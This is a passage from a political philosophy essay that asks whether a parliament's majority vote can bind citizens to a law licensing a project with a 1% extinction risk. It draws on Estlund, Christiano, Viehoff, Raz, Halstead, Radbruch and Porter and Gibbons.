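Doing better than a coin toss is also a very low standard for this decision. A coin toss would grant the licence half the time, for an overall extinction risk of 0.5%. A parliament that granted it 45% of the time would do better but still leave a risk of 0.45%. The jury analogy supports a higher standard. Criminal courts place the burden of proof on the prosecution and convict only if no reasonable doubt remains, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. If wrongly granting the licence is far worse than wrongly refusing it, the procedure should strongly favour refusal. The country's parliament decided by ordinary majority, as it would have for a minor law. Estlund could accept this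 criticism, since he leaves the design of institutions open, but it means that a parliament with authority over most matters may not have authority over this one.

### Could it be wrong to refuse a 1% risk of death?

Even if parliament is competent enough, the Act might still be too great an error to bind anyone. Estlund says that democratic authority extends to many unjust laws, though some could be "too unjust or unjust in the wrong way". Like Rawls, he does not say how to recognise such laws. Normative consent offers a more definite test, which is whether it would be wrong to refuse consent.

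People ordinarily have no duty to accept a serious risk of death for someone else's benefit. Estlund says that bystanders ought to help a drowning swimmer "barring undue risk to themselves", and many people would consider a 1% chance of drowning an undue risk. It seems just as permissible to refuse a 1% risk of death when accepting it would bring others large benefits. The answer changes if the project would protect the person who refuses it. If an asteroid has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and deflecting it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, the project lowers each person's risk by four percentage points. Blocking that project out of spite would be wrong. The Licence Act offers large benefits but no such protection.

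A defender of the Act would object that citizens ought to consent to the regime as a whole, not to each law separately, and that the regime then passes some laws they dislike. The strength of this objection depends on why they ought to consent. Henry Richardson argued against Estlund that people in a working democracy may already trust one another to obey the law, which would leave no urgent need for a promise. Estlund answered that there is still a "compliance gap" between how much people obey now and how much they would obey if they all thought the law bound them. He cites a tax agency's estimate that Americans evaded $353 billion of tax in 2001, and conjectures that the gap is serious enough to oblige everyone to help close it by promising to obey.

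This answer explains why citizens should accept a government's authority over taxes, but it does not support unlimited authority. A citizen who promised to obey every law except one that licensed a serious chance of human extinction would close almost all of the gap. She would not be acting wrongly by leaving that law out of her promise, so her refusal would not be void. But people will disagree about which laws fall under the exception. An opponent of virus research might invoke it against every laboratory, and if enough people did this, the gap would reopen.

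Richardson also asked why it should matter to real people what they would have agreed to in a hypothetical situation. Estlund replies with the third step of his argument, which is that a chance to refuse matters only if refusing would have had some effect, and a void refusal has none. This works if wrongful refusals are void, but William Edmundson found a case where that looks doubtful. A rich man wrongly refuses to give $5 to a starving man. If the refusal were void, we might have to treat the money as though he had handed it over.

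Estlund answers that normative consent creates duties to obey but "permits nothing", so it gives the starving man no right to take the money. This answer may save the theory from Edmundson's example, but it also means that normative consent cannot authorise a risk. At most, it could show that the protester has a duty to leave the gate when the law requires it, not that the operator is permitted to endanger her.

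Estlund's *Normative Consent and Authority* (2018) distinguishes a duty to obey from a liability to be imposed upon. A neighbour who spitefully refuses to let someone fetch their dog from his garden acts wrongly, but if the dog is in no danger, its owner may still have to stay out. Sex is a clearer case, because a refusal counts however bad the reasons for it. Estlund suggests that people have a weightier interest in not being liable to interference than in not having duties, but admits that he cannot yet say where the line falls or why. A 1% chance of death is surely a serious imposition, so a refusal might still count even if turning down the project's benefits were selfish.

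### Who is reasonable enough to object

A person's objection defeats the Act only if she is qualified, and critics have doubted that Estlund can separate qualified people from unqualified ones. David Copp prefers a weaker requirement that considers only views people actually hold. He also finds it somewhat plausible that unanimous consent is enough for legitimacy. On that principle, the project would be legitimate if all 8 billion people agreed to it. Estlund denies this because people change their minds, and a lasting policy should leave them "space to change". He doubts that a middle-aged citizen should have to live with a justification he accepted in college. This reason is especially good for the Licence Act, because people who regretted their agreement might have no way to withdraw it.

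Copp's other objection concerns people who reject the acceptability requirement itself. If they are qualified, the requirement fails its own test and cannot justify anything in politics. Estlund therefore counts them as disqualified, which looks like a trick to exclude critics. He replies that people deserve a justification only if they hold the right view about who deserves one. His example is Mary, who thinks that people who are mistaken about anything have no claim to a justification they can accept. It does seem right to disqualify her, and for a reason unrelated to saving the theory. But Mary's view is extreme, and Copp can agree that it is outrageous while still wondering why his own should count as equally bad.

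Lister argues that the trouble gets worse once we try to list the qualified views. People who hold a listed view must recognise every other view on the list and no view outside it. Suppose four citizens differ in the largest risk of extinction they would accept for great benefits. Ann would accept none, Ben 0.1%, Carla 1% and Dev 5%, and each regards only their immediate neighbours in this order as reasonable. If we count Ann, Ben and Carla as qualified, Ann will deny that Carla belongs, and Carla will insist on adding Dev. Counting only Ben and Carla does not help, because Ben would add Ann and Carla would still add Dev.

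Estlund can stipulate that anyone who rejects the correct list is disqualified. Lister replies that the list would then pass its own test by definition, so we would learn nothing from its passing. This matters for the Licence Act because a government could get its licence by winning the argument over who is qualified. If Ann is qualified, the Act fails. If refusing all risk makes her unreasonable, she loses her veto, and the outcome depends on whether Ben, who also rejects a 1% risk, is qualified.

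### The veto problem

Suppose we settle who is qualified to object, and one of them is a mother who will not let anybody gamble with her children's lives. If one qualified objection is enough to defeat a law, hers defeats the Licence Act. Parliament then considers banning the project, but a man with a fatal disease that the project might cure objects to the ban. He is no crazier or more vicious than she is, so his objection defeats the ban, even though the project must either go ahead or not.

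Lister explains that any unanimity rule needs a default, which is what happens when people do not all agree. The choice of default can decide the outcome under a unanimity rule, though it makes no difference under majority rule. Estlund's default is the absence of authority. If we take that to mean no law about the project, nobody may stop the operator, and the project can go ahead without the Act. But most countries already forbid people to endanger others recklessly. In those countries, the Act is the new use of power, because it removes a protection and the police clear the gate to enforce it.

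It is hard to say which option involves less power. Lister gives the example of extending a law against assault in public to cover assault at home. The state then restricts violent husbands more, but it restricts people who defend the victims less, because they are now preventing a crime. Reasonable people may also disagree about which default is right, and Estlund requires every claim used in political justification to be acceptable to all of them. Lister thinks the requirement therefore fails in its strict form.

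One way out is to ask everyone to choose between a common policy and none. Lister finds this idea in Thomas Nagel's treatment of nuclear weapons. Each possible weapons policy has reasonable opponents, but all reasonable people prefer a single public policy to private militias with bombs. The state may therefore pick a policy democratically. Similarly, all reasonable people might prefer a common rule about extinction risks to letting each laboratory decide for itself. The licence and the ban would then both be eligible, and the 60 to 40 vote could decide between them.

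This is a good argument for having a public rule, but a much weaker one for the Licence Act. Almost any rule is better than letting every laboratory decide for itself. If the risk would be 5% without a rule, a licensing scheme that cut it to 1% would be eligible even if a ban could bring it close to zero. Lister notes that the same reasoning would legitimise many governments that promote one contested view of the good life, since they too are better than no government. Most liberals would take that as a sign that the test is too easy to pass.

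Another way out is to weaken the requirement. Nagel and Jonathan Quong ask only for a plausible justification based on values that reasonable people share. The mother and the sick man both care about saving lives, so either law could meet this weaker requirement, and the majority could choose between them. But Lister points out that Estlund needs the strict version to rule out Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. That proposal also has a plausible justification from shared values, since everyone wants good decisions. A requirement loose enough to let a majority license the project might therefore also let experts take the decision away from the majority.

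Even if both objections count, permitting the project differs from forbidding it because Parliament can lift a ban next year, but nobody can reverse extinction. Suppose the project would save 2 million lives a year. During a ten-year ban, 20 million people would die whom the project would have saved. If researchers used the time to cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the delay would prevent 40 million expected deaths, so it would be worth it. But if the project would save 10 million lives a year, 100 million people would die during the same delay, and those deaths could not be reversed either. Reversibility is a strong reason for starting with a ban, but it does not show that a ban is harmless or that it should last forever.

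Estlund's distinction between obeying and being imposed upon suggests a further asymmetry. A ban gives the operator a duty to stop, and if it is wrong of him to refuse that duty, his refusal is void. The licence exposes the mother and her children to a danger, and her refusal might count even if it were wrong. Her objection would then have more weight than the operator's. But the police would have to enforce the ban, which is also an imposition, and the sick man can complain that the state is forcibly keeping a willing rescuer away from him. His complaint is stronger than that of someone nobody happened to help. It is therefore reasonable to favour the mother while accepting that the sick man has grounds for complaint.

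Nagel accepts that some disputes may have no legitimate solution, and that people may then have to choose between illegitimate government and no government. On this view, a parliament that could justify neither the licence nor the ban to every reasonable person would still have to choose one, on some ground other than acceptability.

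## Valid laws that lack authority: intolerable injustice and unequal citizenship

Some laws are so unjust that hardly anyone thinks they bind, whatever reasonable people might accept. German courts had to deal with such laws after 1945, because people on trial for what they had done under Hitler could often cite a statute in their defence. Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former justice minister, discusses several of these trials in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946). He reports that a court in Wiesbaden held that the statutes confiscating Jewish property had been void from the moment they were enacted. In Thuringia, a clerk named Puttfarken received a life sentence because he had denounced a merchant for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer, and the merchant had been executed. The court convicted Puttfarken as an accomplice to murder, which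 implied that the judges who had sentenced the merchant to death were murderers.

Radbruch wanted courts to be able to reject criminal statutes, but he did not want every judge to throw out laws he disliked. His solution, now known as Radbruch's formula, has two parts:

- An enacted law prevails even if it is unjust, unless its conflict with justice reaches "such an intolerable degree" that it must yield.
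- A statute is not law at all if its makers did not even attempt justice and deliberately betrayed equality.

The presumption in favour of enacted law comes from the value of legal certainty. Radbruch thought any statute better than none, because people at least know what the law is, and he regarded this certainty as part of justice. He admitted that he could not say more precisely when injustice becomes intolerable.

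He also blamed the positivist slogan "a law is a law" for leaving German lawyers defenceless. That is unfair to positivists like Hart, who thought a rule could be valid and still not deserve obedience. Whether an evil statute is void or merely lacks authority hardly matters to a citizen deciding what to do, but it matters a great deal to a criminal court, which is not supposed to punish people for acts that were lawful at the time.

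This problem returned after German reunification, when prosecutors charged East German border guards with shooting people who had tried to escape to the West. The guards argued that East German law had allowed them to fire. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, upheld the convictions of two guards who had killed a young man at the Berlin Wall. The court drew on Radbruch's formula but hesitated to equate the shootings with Nazi mass murder. It therefore also relied on a human rights treaty that East Germany had ratified, which gave it a more definite measure of what was intolerable. The Constitutional Court accepted the result in 1996.

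The East German legislature had not been fairly elected, so the guards could not say that the dead man owed his fellow citizens respect for a decision in which he had an equal say. The Licence Act's defenders can make this argument to the protester at the gate. Radbruch weighed injustice only against legal certainty, which a dictator's statute can also provide. His formula therefore leaves open how much more injustice, if any, people must put up with when a law comes from a fair vote. The Act is also not an easy case for the formula. Its sponsors did not deliberately betray equality, since they exposed themselves to the same danger as everyone else, and the two sides dispute whether a 1% risk of extinction is "intolerable".

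### How a majority can defeat its own authority

Christiano argues that the reasons for having democracy also limit its authority. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that this authority does not extend to violations of democratic and liberal rights. He sets out the structure of the argument more briefly in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), part of an exchange with three critics.

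He starts from the view that a just society advances everyone's interests equally, but people disagree about what this requires. If a minister worked out the perfectly equal policy and imposed it, anyone who disagreed would see only a powerful man getting his way. The policy would fail the test of public equality, which requires that people be treated equally and be able to see that they are. Giving citizens an equal say passes the test because each citizen can see that her vote counted the same as anyone else's, even if she thinks the result is wrong.

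*The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten, 2011) explains what someone loses if the others exclude her. Nobody corrects for their biases against her, she no longer feels at home in her society, and they do not recognise her as an equal. These losses also explain the duty to obey. Citizens share a single system of law, so they cannot each live under the laws they think best. If a citizen obeyed only when her own side won, she would deny the others the equal say she claims for herself. On Christiano's view, she must therefore comply even with an unjust law.

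An equal say is particularly suitable when people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. Christiano thinks most people in a modern state meet this condition, because the same courts, schools and public services affect nearly all of their fundamental interests. The stakes need to be roughly equal only across the whole system of law and policy, so it doesn't matter that farmers care more about a farm bill than dentists do.

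Public equality also supports freedom of conscience, association and expression, and a right to privacy. When people disagree about how to live, these freedoms let each of them see that nobody else's way of life has official priority over their own. The same principle therefore supports both the majority's power and the individual's rights.

Suppose that parliament votes 60 to 40 to take the vote away from everyone who rents a home. A renter normally has reason to obey laws she opposes, because the decision treated her as an equal and she would be treating the majority as inferiors if she defied it. Christiano says that a law like this one *undercuts* the assembly's authority, because it publicly ranks her below homeowners and so destroys that reason. He contrasts this with a *countervailing* consideration, which leaves the reason in place but may outweigh it. Only the offending law loses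 its authority. The renter must still pay her taxes, and she may have practical reasons to comply even with the voting law, for instance if open defiance would bring down a legal system that is otherwise good.

Christiano deliberately keeps the limit narrow, holding that even a major injustice does not undercut authority unless it amounts to public inequality. This is reasonable because if grave injustice were enough, any losing side that thought itself gravely wronged could ignore the result, and votes would settle only the disputes people cared about least.

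### People who always lose, and people who have too little

Equal votes do not guarantee everyone an effective say. If 70% of a country vote one way on every issue and 30% vote the other way, the laws would be the same if the 30% never voted. Christiano calls such a group a persistent minority. In most democracies, people who lose on taxes can win on schools by joining with different allies. A persistent minority has no such allies because people divide the same way on every issue, perhaps by religion or ethnicity. Christiano gives indigenous peoples as the clearest example.

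In Christiano's view, a persistent minority is worse off in the same ways as people without a vote, so its existence itself violates public equality, even if the majority acts in good faith. He proposes giving the group partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. According to Ten, Christiano's book also sets a minimum standard for results, under which a group suffers injustice if its interests fall below some threshold.

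An economic minimum is also necessary, since people need some resources to exercise their rights. Usually no single statute is responsible for destitution, so it weakens the assembly's authority in general rather than the authority of a particular law. Christiano says in his book that people without this minimum need not accept as extensive a right to rule as others must. Ten finds this unclear, because an injustice to some citizens ought to affect every citizen's duties.

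### A danger for everyone and a danger for one province

Comparing two versions of the Licence Act shows where this limit falls. The nationwide licence is the original Act, under which everyone in the country faces a 1% chance of death. The regional licence permits a different project, whose benefits the whole country shares. This project has a 1% chance of killing the 20 million inhabitants of one poor province and cannot harm anyone else.

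The nationwide licence does not violate public equality in any obvious way. Nobody loses the right to vote or protest, and members of parliament run the same risk as everyone else. A citizen may think the Act appallingly unjust, but she cannot say that it publicly treats her as less important than others.

People in the province have a better case, though the unequal danger is not enough to prove it. Somebody has to live nearest the dam, just as the farmer at Kalkar had to live near the reactor. If the province wins its share of other disputes, and parliament chose the site for its geology, the regional licence may just be one unlucky result in a fair system. But if the province has lost every important national vote for decades, its inhabitants have a say in name only, and the other 380 million people are using that to keep the benefits and leave them with the danger. The case is clearest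 if parliament turned down an equally suitable site near the capital because it considered the people there more important.

Christiano's limit applies more readily to the regional licence than to the original Act, although the licence causes 200,000 expected deaths and the Act causes 80 million worldwide, 400 times as many. We should expect this of a limit based on equality, but it means that public equality cannot be the only thing that determines whether people must put up with a law. Anyone who thinks that a duty to obey should weaken as the danger grows has to treat the danger as a countervailing consideration. Christiano allows for such considerations, but his theory of public equality does not determine how much they weigh.

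An opponent of the nationwide licence might reply that the core liberal rights must include a right not to be killed, although Christiano's list concerns conscience, association, expression and privacy. His argument for an economic minimum seems to support the opponent, because if authority weakens when people are too poor to use their rights, it should surely also weaken when they are killed. But the Act has a 99% chance of leaving everyone's rights as they were, and many ordinary laws slightly raise some people's risk of death. The opponent would therefore need to say how large a risk amounts to a violation, and the principle of public equality does not specify that threshold.

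### What the critics said

Ten is doubtful that Christiano can include an economic minimum and still keep procedures separate from results. Poverty stops people from using their rights, but so does a bad education. If every such failing weakened parliament's authority, many unjust policies would weaken it, and the fairness of the procedure would matter less.

Ten makes the same point about persistent minorities. Their interests may happen to cluster without anyone having decided to treat them as inferior, and they vote and speak as freely as everyone else. A majority may inflict worse injustices on desperate migrants, or on criminals given excessive sentences because voters believe myths about prison. Ten asks why these injustices should not undercut authority too.

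Christiano replies that a persistent minority lacks the means to affect law and policy. That reasonably answers the point about clustering, because a vote that can never change anything gives people little of what they wanted from it. The reply works less well for the prisoners, who may have no more chance of changing sentencing law than a persistent minority has of changing land law if the popular myths are strong enough. It also works less well for a town beside a dangerous plant if the town usually wins its share of national votes but loses the one on which its survival depends. On Christiano's view the town has suffered at most a major injustice, but on a view closer to Ten's, which looks at the depth of the injustice, it might have no duty to accept the result.

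Brettschneider (2011), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, raises the opposite objection. He agrees that some democratic laws should not stand, but denies that they lose all their authority. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for coffee and stops on the way to help the victim of an accident. She does the right thing, but the promise still has some force, so she should apologise or meet the friend later. Brettschneider thinks a democratic law keeps some force in the same way, even if it violates public equality and citizens are right to break it. This would explain why people who engage in civil disobedience often accept their punishment. He suspects that Christiano, by holding that such a law loses all its authority, treats democracy as merely a means to equality.

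Christiano answers that something can be valuable in itself but only under certain conditions. We usually think pleasure is good in itself, but we may see no good in a sadist's pleasure. Similarly, an equal say can be valuable for its own sake but lose that value if people use it to deny one another's equality.

Christiano then gives a counterexample to Brettschneider's view. A legislature forbids one innocent citizen to vote in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried weight, the wishes of millions of voters should easily outweigh the loss of one or two ballots. Yet nearly everyone thinks the law should be overturned. Brettschneider could say that the insult to the citizen's standing is much weightier than the lost ballots, but he would then have to explain why no majority is ever large enough to outweigh it. Christiano also thinks that people who accept punishment for civil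 disobedience may show good faith, or loyalty to the legal system as a whole, without showing any respect for the particular law. He adds that the laws Martin Luther King opposed did not have strong democratic credentials.

If the regional licence undercuts parliament's authority, the protester at the gate owes the majority nothing for having ignored its decision, though she may still have reasons to be peaceful. On Brettschneider's view, by contrast, she may be right to block the gate, but she should do it openly and accept her arrest. His view has an advantage for the nationwide licence, because a greater danger can weigh more heavily against the vote. But it does not specify how heavily, so she and the majority could both accept it and still disagree about whether she should go home.

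### Why obey a law that is not the best one

Christiano and Brettschneider agree that people have a duty to obey a law made by an equal vote, at least when the law does not violate anyone's equality. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), accepts that this is true of many laws but thinks the usual arguments for it, including Christiano's, fail.

One of these arguments is that a citizen who defies a vote treats her own judgement as better than everyone else's. Viehoff answers that her reason for acting is normally the law's actual injustice, not her judgement that it is unjust. If she is wrong about the injustice, she had no such reason. She can therefore accept that everyone, herself included, should obey democratic decisions unless they really are unjust. Likewise, the protester can say that she is blocking the gate because the project might kill everyone, and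 that her own opinion has no special status. She may be mistaken and should take that into account, but the reason is caution rather than equality.

Viehoff takes Christiano's argument to rest on respect for other people's judgement, and he denies that such respect requires obedience. We can respect someone's capacity to judge by letting her speak and vote, without treating her conclusion as binding. We also cannot obey out of respect for the correctness of her conclusion, since the question of obedience arises when we think the majority is wrong. An appeal to self-rule does not help either, because when a vote binds everyone, each citizen gains a tiny share of control over millions of other lives and loses a large share of control over her own.

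Viehoff's own argument starts from friendship and marriage. A husband who earns far more than his wife could get his way in every quarrel by reminding her that she cannot afford to leave. If they want to be equals, he must not use this advantage, even when he is right. Viehoff thinks fellow citizens should also avoid ruling one another through unequal power. But they disagree about justice and still need common rules. If they may not force a solution on one another and cannot agree on one, they can get common rules only by treating the outcome of an equal procedure as binding.

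This explains how a law can bind people even though a better one was available. Viehoff imagines a taxpayer who knows that the tax code would be slightly more just if it contained an exemption that applied only to him. He could bring about the better system on his own by not paying, and the rest of the code would work as before, so the need for coordination gives him no reason to pay. Not paying would still be wrong, because he would be deciding a question that belongs to all taxpayers by using a power that the others lack.

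An engineer at the licensed site who secretly disabled the machine would also be settling a public dispute with an advantage that others lack. Viehoff's argument gives her a real reason not to do it, which the arguments he rejects do not. But the reason has limits, and Viehoff expects even democracies to have "authority gaps", laws that the state makes and enforces but that do not bind some of the people they apply to.

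Valid laws can lack authority where citizens have very unequal political power. Viehoff does not require perfect equality, which no existing democracy has, because obeying an imperfect procedure may still bring people closer to equality than defying it would. Valid laws can also lack authority when the procedure that produced them is too unlikely to reach good decisions. To apply this second test, Viehoff would have the engineer ask whether a general rule permitting disobedience in such cases would do enough for justice to make up for the damage to equality, and not just whether the Licence Act is bad. This damage can occur even if nobody disobeys. If engineers announced that they would sabotage any project they thought too dangerous, parliament would have to bargain with them, and they would have more power than other voters.

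A narrow rule that permitted disobedience only when there was a serious chance of human extinction would give engineers less of this power and might prevent an enormous loss. It seems likely to pass Viehoff's test if engineers are good at recognising such cases. If they are not, the rule could lead them to sabotage a safe and valuable project, or one that protects people against some other danger.

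Viehoff's remaining limit concerns voters' motives. Equal power makes a relationship valuable only if people also care about one another's interests, so a majority that votes purely for its own benefit cannot rely on his argument. This is another reason to doubt the authority of the regional licence, whose supporters may just want the benefits without the danger. The limit can also affect the nationwide licence, because an equal chance of death is a greater loss for some voters than for others. A 1% chance of dying now shortens life expectancy by about seven months for a voter with 60 years left to live, but by only about 18 days for one with five years left, who may also badly need the cure that the project promises. If most of the 60% thought only of themselves, the younger people they outvoted would have less reason to defer to them. However, it is hard to know why millions of people voted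 as they did, and the losing side will be tempted to assume that the majority was selfish.

### Can a law defeat itself by risking the last election?

Christiano's premises suggest a more ambitious argument against the nationwide licence, though he does not make it in his replies. Parliament has authority because its procedure gives everybody an equal say. A law that takes this say away from even one innocent citizen, for even one election, has no authority. The Licence Act could end all elections, which would take it away from everybody forever. If the country has 300 million voters, the Act destroys an expected 3 million votes at the next election alone. It would be odd if the loss of one vote could deprive a law of authority but an expected loss of 3 million could not.

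But Christiano objects to the law in the case of the single citizen because it publicly treats her as less than an equal, not because of the number of votes involved. Extinction would not rank anyone below anyone else. His argument condemns a law that replaced elections with a dictator because it would rank everyone else below the person who ruled them. If the inhabitants of a small state voted to merge with a larger democracy, they would also end their own parliament's elections, but without treating one another as inferiors. Public equality is a principle about how people should share power while they live together, and it does not obviously require them to ensure that there will always be people to share it.

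The reconstruction also has trouble with laws that only risk ending democracy. Christiano's limit applies when an assembly *knowingly* passes a law that clearly violates the core of people's rights. A law barring renters from voting does this by its own terms, whereas the Licence Act would do it only by accident. Parliaments also accept some chance of ending democracy when they go to war or join a nuclear alliance. If any such chance defeated a law's authority, these decisions would never bind anyone. If only a large chance does so, we need a threshold, and the idea of self-defeat does not supply one.

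Viehoff's theory gives the reconstruction some support. He says in a footnote that equal control has to hold over the course of a relationship, not at each moment, which is why taking turns can be fair. People who lose a vote can normally expect further chances to get their way. The Licence Act might make this vote the last one, so the 40% might never get their turn. Yet they had an equal say in the vote they lost, so this is more a reason for them to resent the Act than a denial of their equality.

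A 17-year-old has a stronger complaint. The country can justify refusing her a vote this year partly because she will have one next year and for the rest of her life. The Act puts those later votes at risk, and unlike the adults, she had no say in the decision. The inequality would be between people alive at the same time, as Christiano's argument requires. But the Act creates only a 1% chance of that inequality, and legislators also impose risks on teenagers when they set speed limits. Her complaint is a reason to demand much stronger grounds for the Act than for an ordinary law, but it does not prove that the Act has no authority.

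## Whether very high stakes override democratic procedure

Christiano and Viehoff ask how citizens treat one another, so neither gives much guidance about how large a danger a majority may accept. A blunter objection to the Licence Act is that the stakes are too high to leave to a vote. Instrumentalists, who judge a decision procedure by the quality of its results, can easily accept this objection. If people should obey parliament because its laws usually protect them, that reason seems to disappear when a law might kill them all. But somebody has to recognise when a law is that dangerous, and the members who voted for the Act may have thought they were protecting people too.

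### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz holds that an authority exists to serve the people it directs. They already have reasons to act in certain ways, for instance to avoid poisoning their neighbours, but they may be bad at working out what those reasons require. Himma quotes Raz's test, the normal justification thesis, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. Under this test, an authority normally justifies its claim over someone by showing that she would probably comply better with her own reasons by treating its directives as binding than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a householder who knows no chemistry will dispose of solvents more safely by following the regulations than by guessing.

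Kirby's *The Service Conception* identifies two further conditions. Under the dependence condition, directives should be based on reasons that the people concerned already have. The independence condition protects matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide badly, such as whom to marry. The Licence Act easily meets the independence condition, since avoiding extinction matters more than deciding for oneself how to avoid it. It may not meet the dependence condition, because citizens have strong reasons not to kill foreigners, and a parliament that counted only lives at home would have ignored 76 million of the 80 million expected deaths.

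Raz's test compares parliament's judgement with each person's own, so the same law can bind one citizen and not another. A protester who knows nothing about the technology may do best to defer, while an engineer who has found a flaw in the risk assessment may not. Christiano would give both the same duty because each had an equal say.

Parliament does not lose its authority by making a single mistake. Someone who obeyed it only when she agreed would be following her own judgement, and would lose the benefit of having an authority. Parliament's authority depends on how well she would do overall by obeying it, with mistakes weighted by their size, as in Estlund's theory.

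Suppose parliament licenses 1,000 projects. One is the project in the Licence Act, and the other 999 are harmless and would each save 100,000 lives. A protester has a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous project, but she would also mistake 5% of the harmless ones for dangerous. Parliament is right about 999 projects, while she is right about roughly 950. Yet if she could stop every project she thought dangerous, she would prevent 72 million expected deaths, and the harmless projects she stopped would have saved about 5 million lives. On these figures, she complies better with her reasons by ignoring parliament, even though about 98% of the projects she stopped would be harmless.

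The result depends on how well she can tell the dangerous project from the others. If she identifies it only 5% of the time, the same rate at which she condemns harmless ones, she would prevent 4 million expected deaths but still lose about 5 million lives. She can't show that her rate is 90% rather than 5%, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting extinctions.

This uncertainty may be a problem for parliament. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises Raz for holding that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds it hard to tell whether Raz's theory includes such a requirement. If it does, parliament probably has no authority over unprecedented dangers, because no one can check that it judges them better than the protester does. If it doesn't, parliament may have that authority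 without anyone being able to know it. Neither answer shows that the protester is a good judge of the danger.

*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* makes a different criticism, arguing that the normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democracy is legitimate. One reason to doubt the thesis is that its test ignores equal votes, so a dictator with excellent advisers could pass it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledges that many people found his account implausible and that it may seem too thin, but he defends a modified version. He also considers whether political authority needs a special bond between a government and its people, formed by consent or by belonging to the community. Such a bond might explain why a citizen owes something to her own parliament that she does not owe to a better-informed foreign one.

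### The claim that nearly everyone already agrees

Many philosophers who value equal votes for their own sake still think some results are too terrible to accept. Halstead (2016), in *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, argues that this commits them to much more than they realise. He calls an outcome a "high stakes error" if it is severely unjust regardless of the procedure that produced it. His thesis compares two sets of procedures that a society could feasibly use for the same decision. If every procedure in the first set would produce a high stakes error and none in the second would, the society ought to choose from the second, even if none of the procedures in it is democratic. The thesis would also require a vote if only a vote could avoid the error, so it does not favour experts as such.

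Halstead argues that democracies commit such errors all the time, not only in rare emergencies. The United States held 560,000 people in jail or prison for non-violent drug offences in 2010. Many democracies have failed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, which create a more than 1% risk of warming above 6°C. He also lists factory farming, the war on terror, immigration controls and meagre foreign aid. If undemocratic procedures would avoid these errors, then democracies ought to use such procedures in most areas of policy. Halstead does not try to prove that undemocratic procedures would avoid them, and he is unsure whether they would.

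Halstead's claim that almost all democratic theorists accept the thesis is only partly right. It fits Raz well, as it does theorists who would give up democracy to prevent any injustice at all, among whom Halstead counts Brian Barry and Bruce Ackerman. His one possible exception is Jeremy Waldron, though he thinks even Waldron later moved away from pure proceduralism.

Other theorists Halstead cites fit less well. Halstead classes Estlund as a pure instrumentalist, but Estlund denies experts the right to rule, even if they know better, whenever someone could reasonably object to their rule. Halstead quotes Joshua Cohen as saying that political equality normally overrides everything "apart from the most fundamental requirements of justice". This limits political equality but leaves open who may decide when a majority exceeds the limit. In discussing Christiano, Halstead moves from the claim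 that we are *permitted* to protect fundamental rights by undemocratic means to the claim that we *ought* to. Christiano's limit is also narrower, because he thinks laws keep their authority despite many severe injustices.

Most of these philosophers agree that a majority may not do whatever it likes, but they agree much less about whether someone else should decide instead. For example, a law that licensed a massacre would bind nobody, but that would not give the chief of police the authority to make laws.

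The thesis also needs adjusting to cover the Licence Act, because it concerns errors that procedures would "actually" produce, and there is a 99% chance that the Act kills nobody. Halstead would presumably count the risk itself as an injustice, since he lists the neglect of existential risks among democracies' errors. The thesis would then need a threshold to distinguish the Act from an ordinary road-building programme.

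In online discussion of the thesis, one reader asked how much better an undemocratic decision must be before it may replace a vote, and said his own guesses ranged over several orders of magnitude. The reply was that nobody draws the line precisely and that there is no satisfying way to draw it. Another reader worried that the argument would justify a utilitarian dictator who expropriated the rich, which most of the philosophers in question would take as a sign that it proves too much. A third pointed out that there are often options between a free vote and no vote. For example, parliament could require that a fund go to global health and let citizens choose the projects. For dangerous technologies, the equivalent might be a vote among several plans that all keep the risk very low.

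### Would Rawls's parties insist on democracy?

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, reach a milder conclusion from premises that appeal to democrats like Rawls. The parties in Rawls's original position do not know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Presumably nobody would want their ancestors to have followed principles that made extinction more likely. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century is about one in six, and argue that the parties would care greatly about the risk even if it were a tenth as large.

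The parties also know general facts about politics, and these include three defects of democracy:

- Voters are ignorant, because learning about politics takes time and one vote hardly ever changes the result.
- They are often irrational, for a similar reason. A partisan who moderates her views may lose friends, while her mistakes at the ballot box cost her almost nothing.
- Democracies are short-termist. Politicians win elections by offering benefits that people can see now, and the later generations who pay for them cannot vote those politicians out.

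Existential risks are mostly remote, individually improbable and hard to understand, so such voters are poorly suited to dealing with them. Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man betting on several races who sees one horse hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in a worse state, but he has some reason not to put all his money on this one.

Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties in Rawls's original position have reason to drop equal political liberty from the requirements of justice and to adopt "political experimentalism". Societies could then try some undemocratic systems, such as giving informed voters more power, as long as they kept Rawls's other requirements, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls already leaves open whether a just society should have private or socialist ownership, because the answer depends on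 the society's circumstances. Porter and Gibbons think the choice of political system may also depend on circumstances.

They do not claim to know which system would minimise existential risk, and they leave open that it could be democracy. They also claim only that the parties have a significant reason to drop the requirement, and they accept that other considerations might outweigh that reason. The most important is Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect.

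With these caveats, the argument is hard to refute, but it supports rather little. No system is certain to minimise existential risk in all circumstances, so the same doubt applies to every alternative to democracy. The argument is also about which constitutions could be just, and it does not justify the protester in setting aside a vote under the constitution she has.

The evidence these experiments are meant to produce would be hard to get, because even many years without a disaster would barely help anyone tell a safer system from a more dangerous one. Porter and Gibbons recognise that nobody can wait for the catastrophe, and suggest comparing how well systems promote informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. This is sensible, but a government could manage pensions and flood defences well and still misjudge a new technology.

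An experiment might also be hard to end. Porter and Gibbons count a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Rulers who hold power without equal elections are harder to remove, and their promise to respect the other liberties protects people only as far as it can be enforced. The parties should therefore worry about existential risks that the experiments create as well as those they might reduce.

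### More equal votes, or fewer

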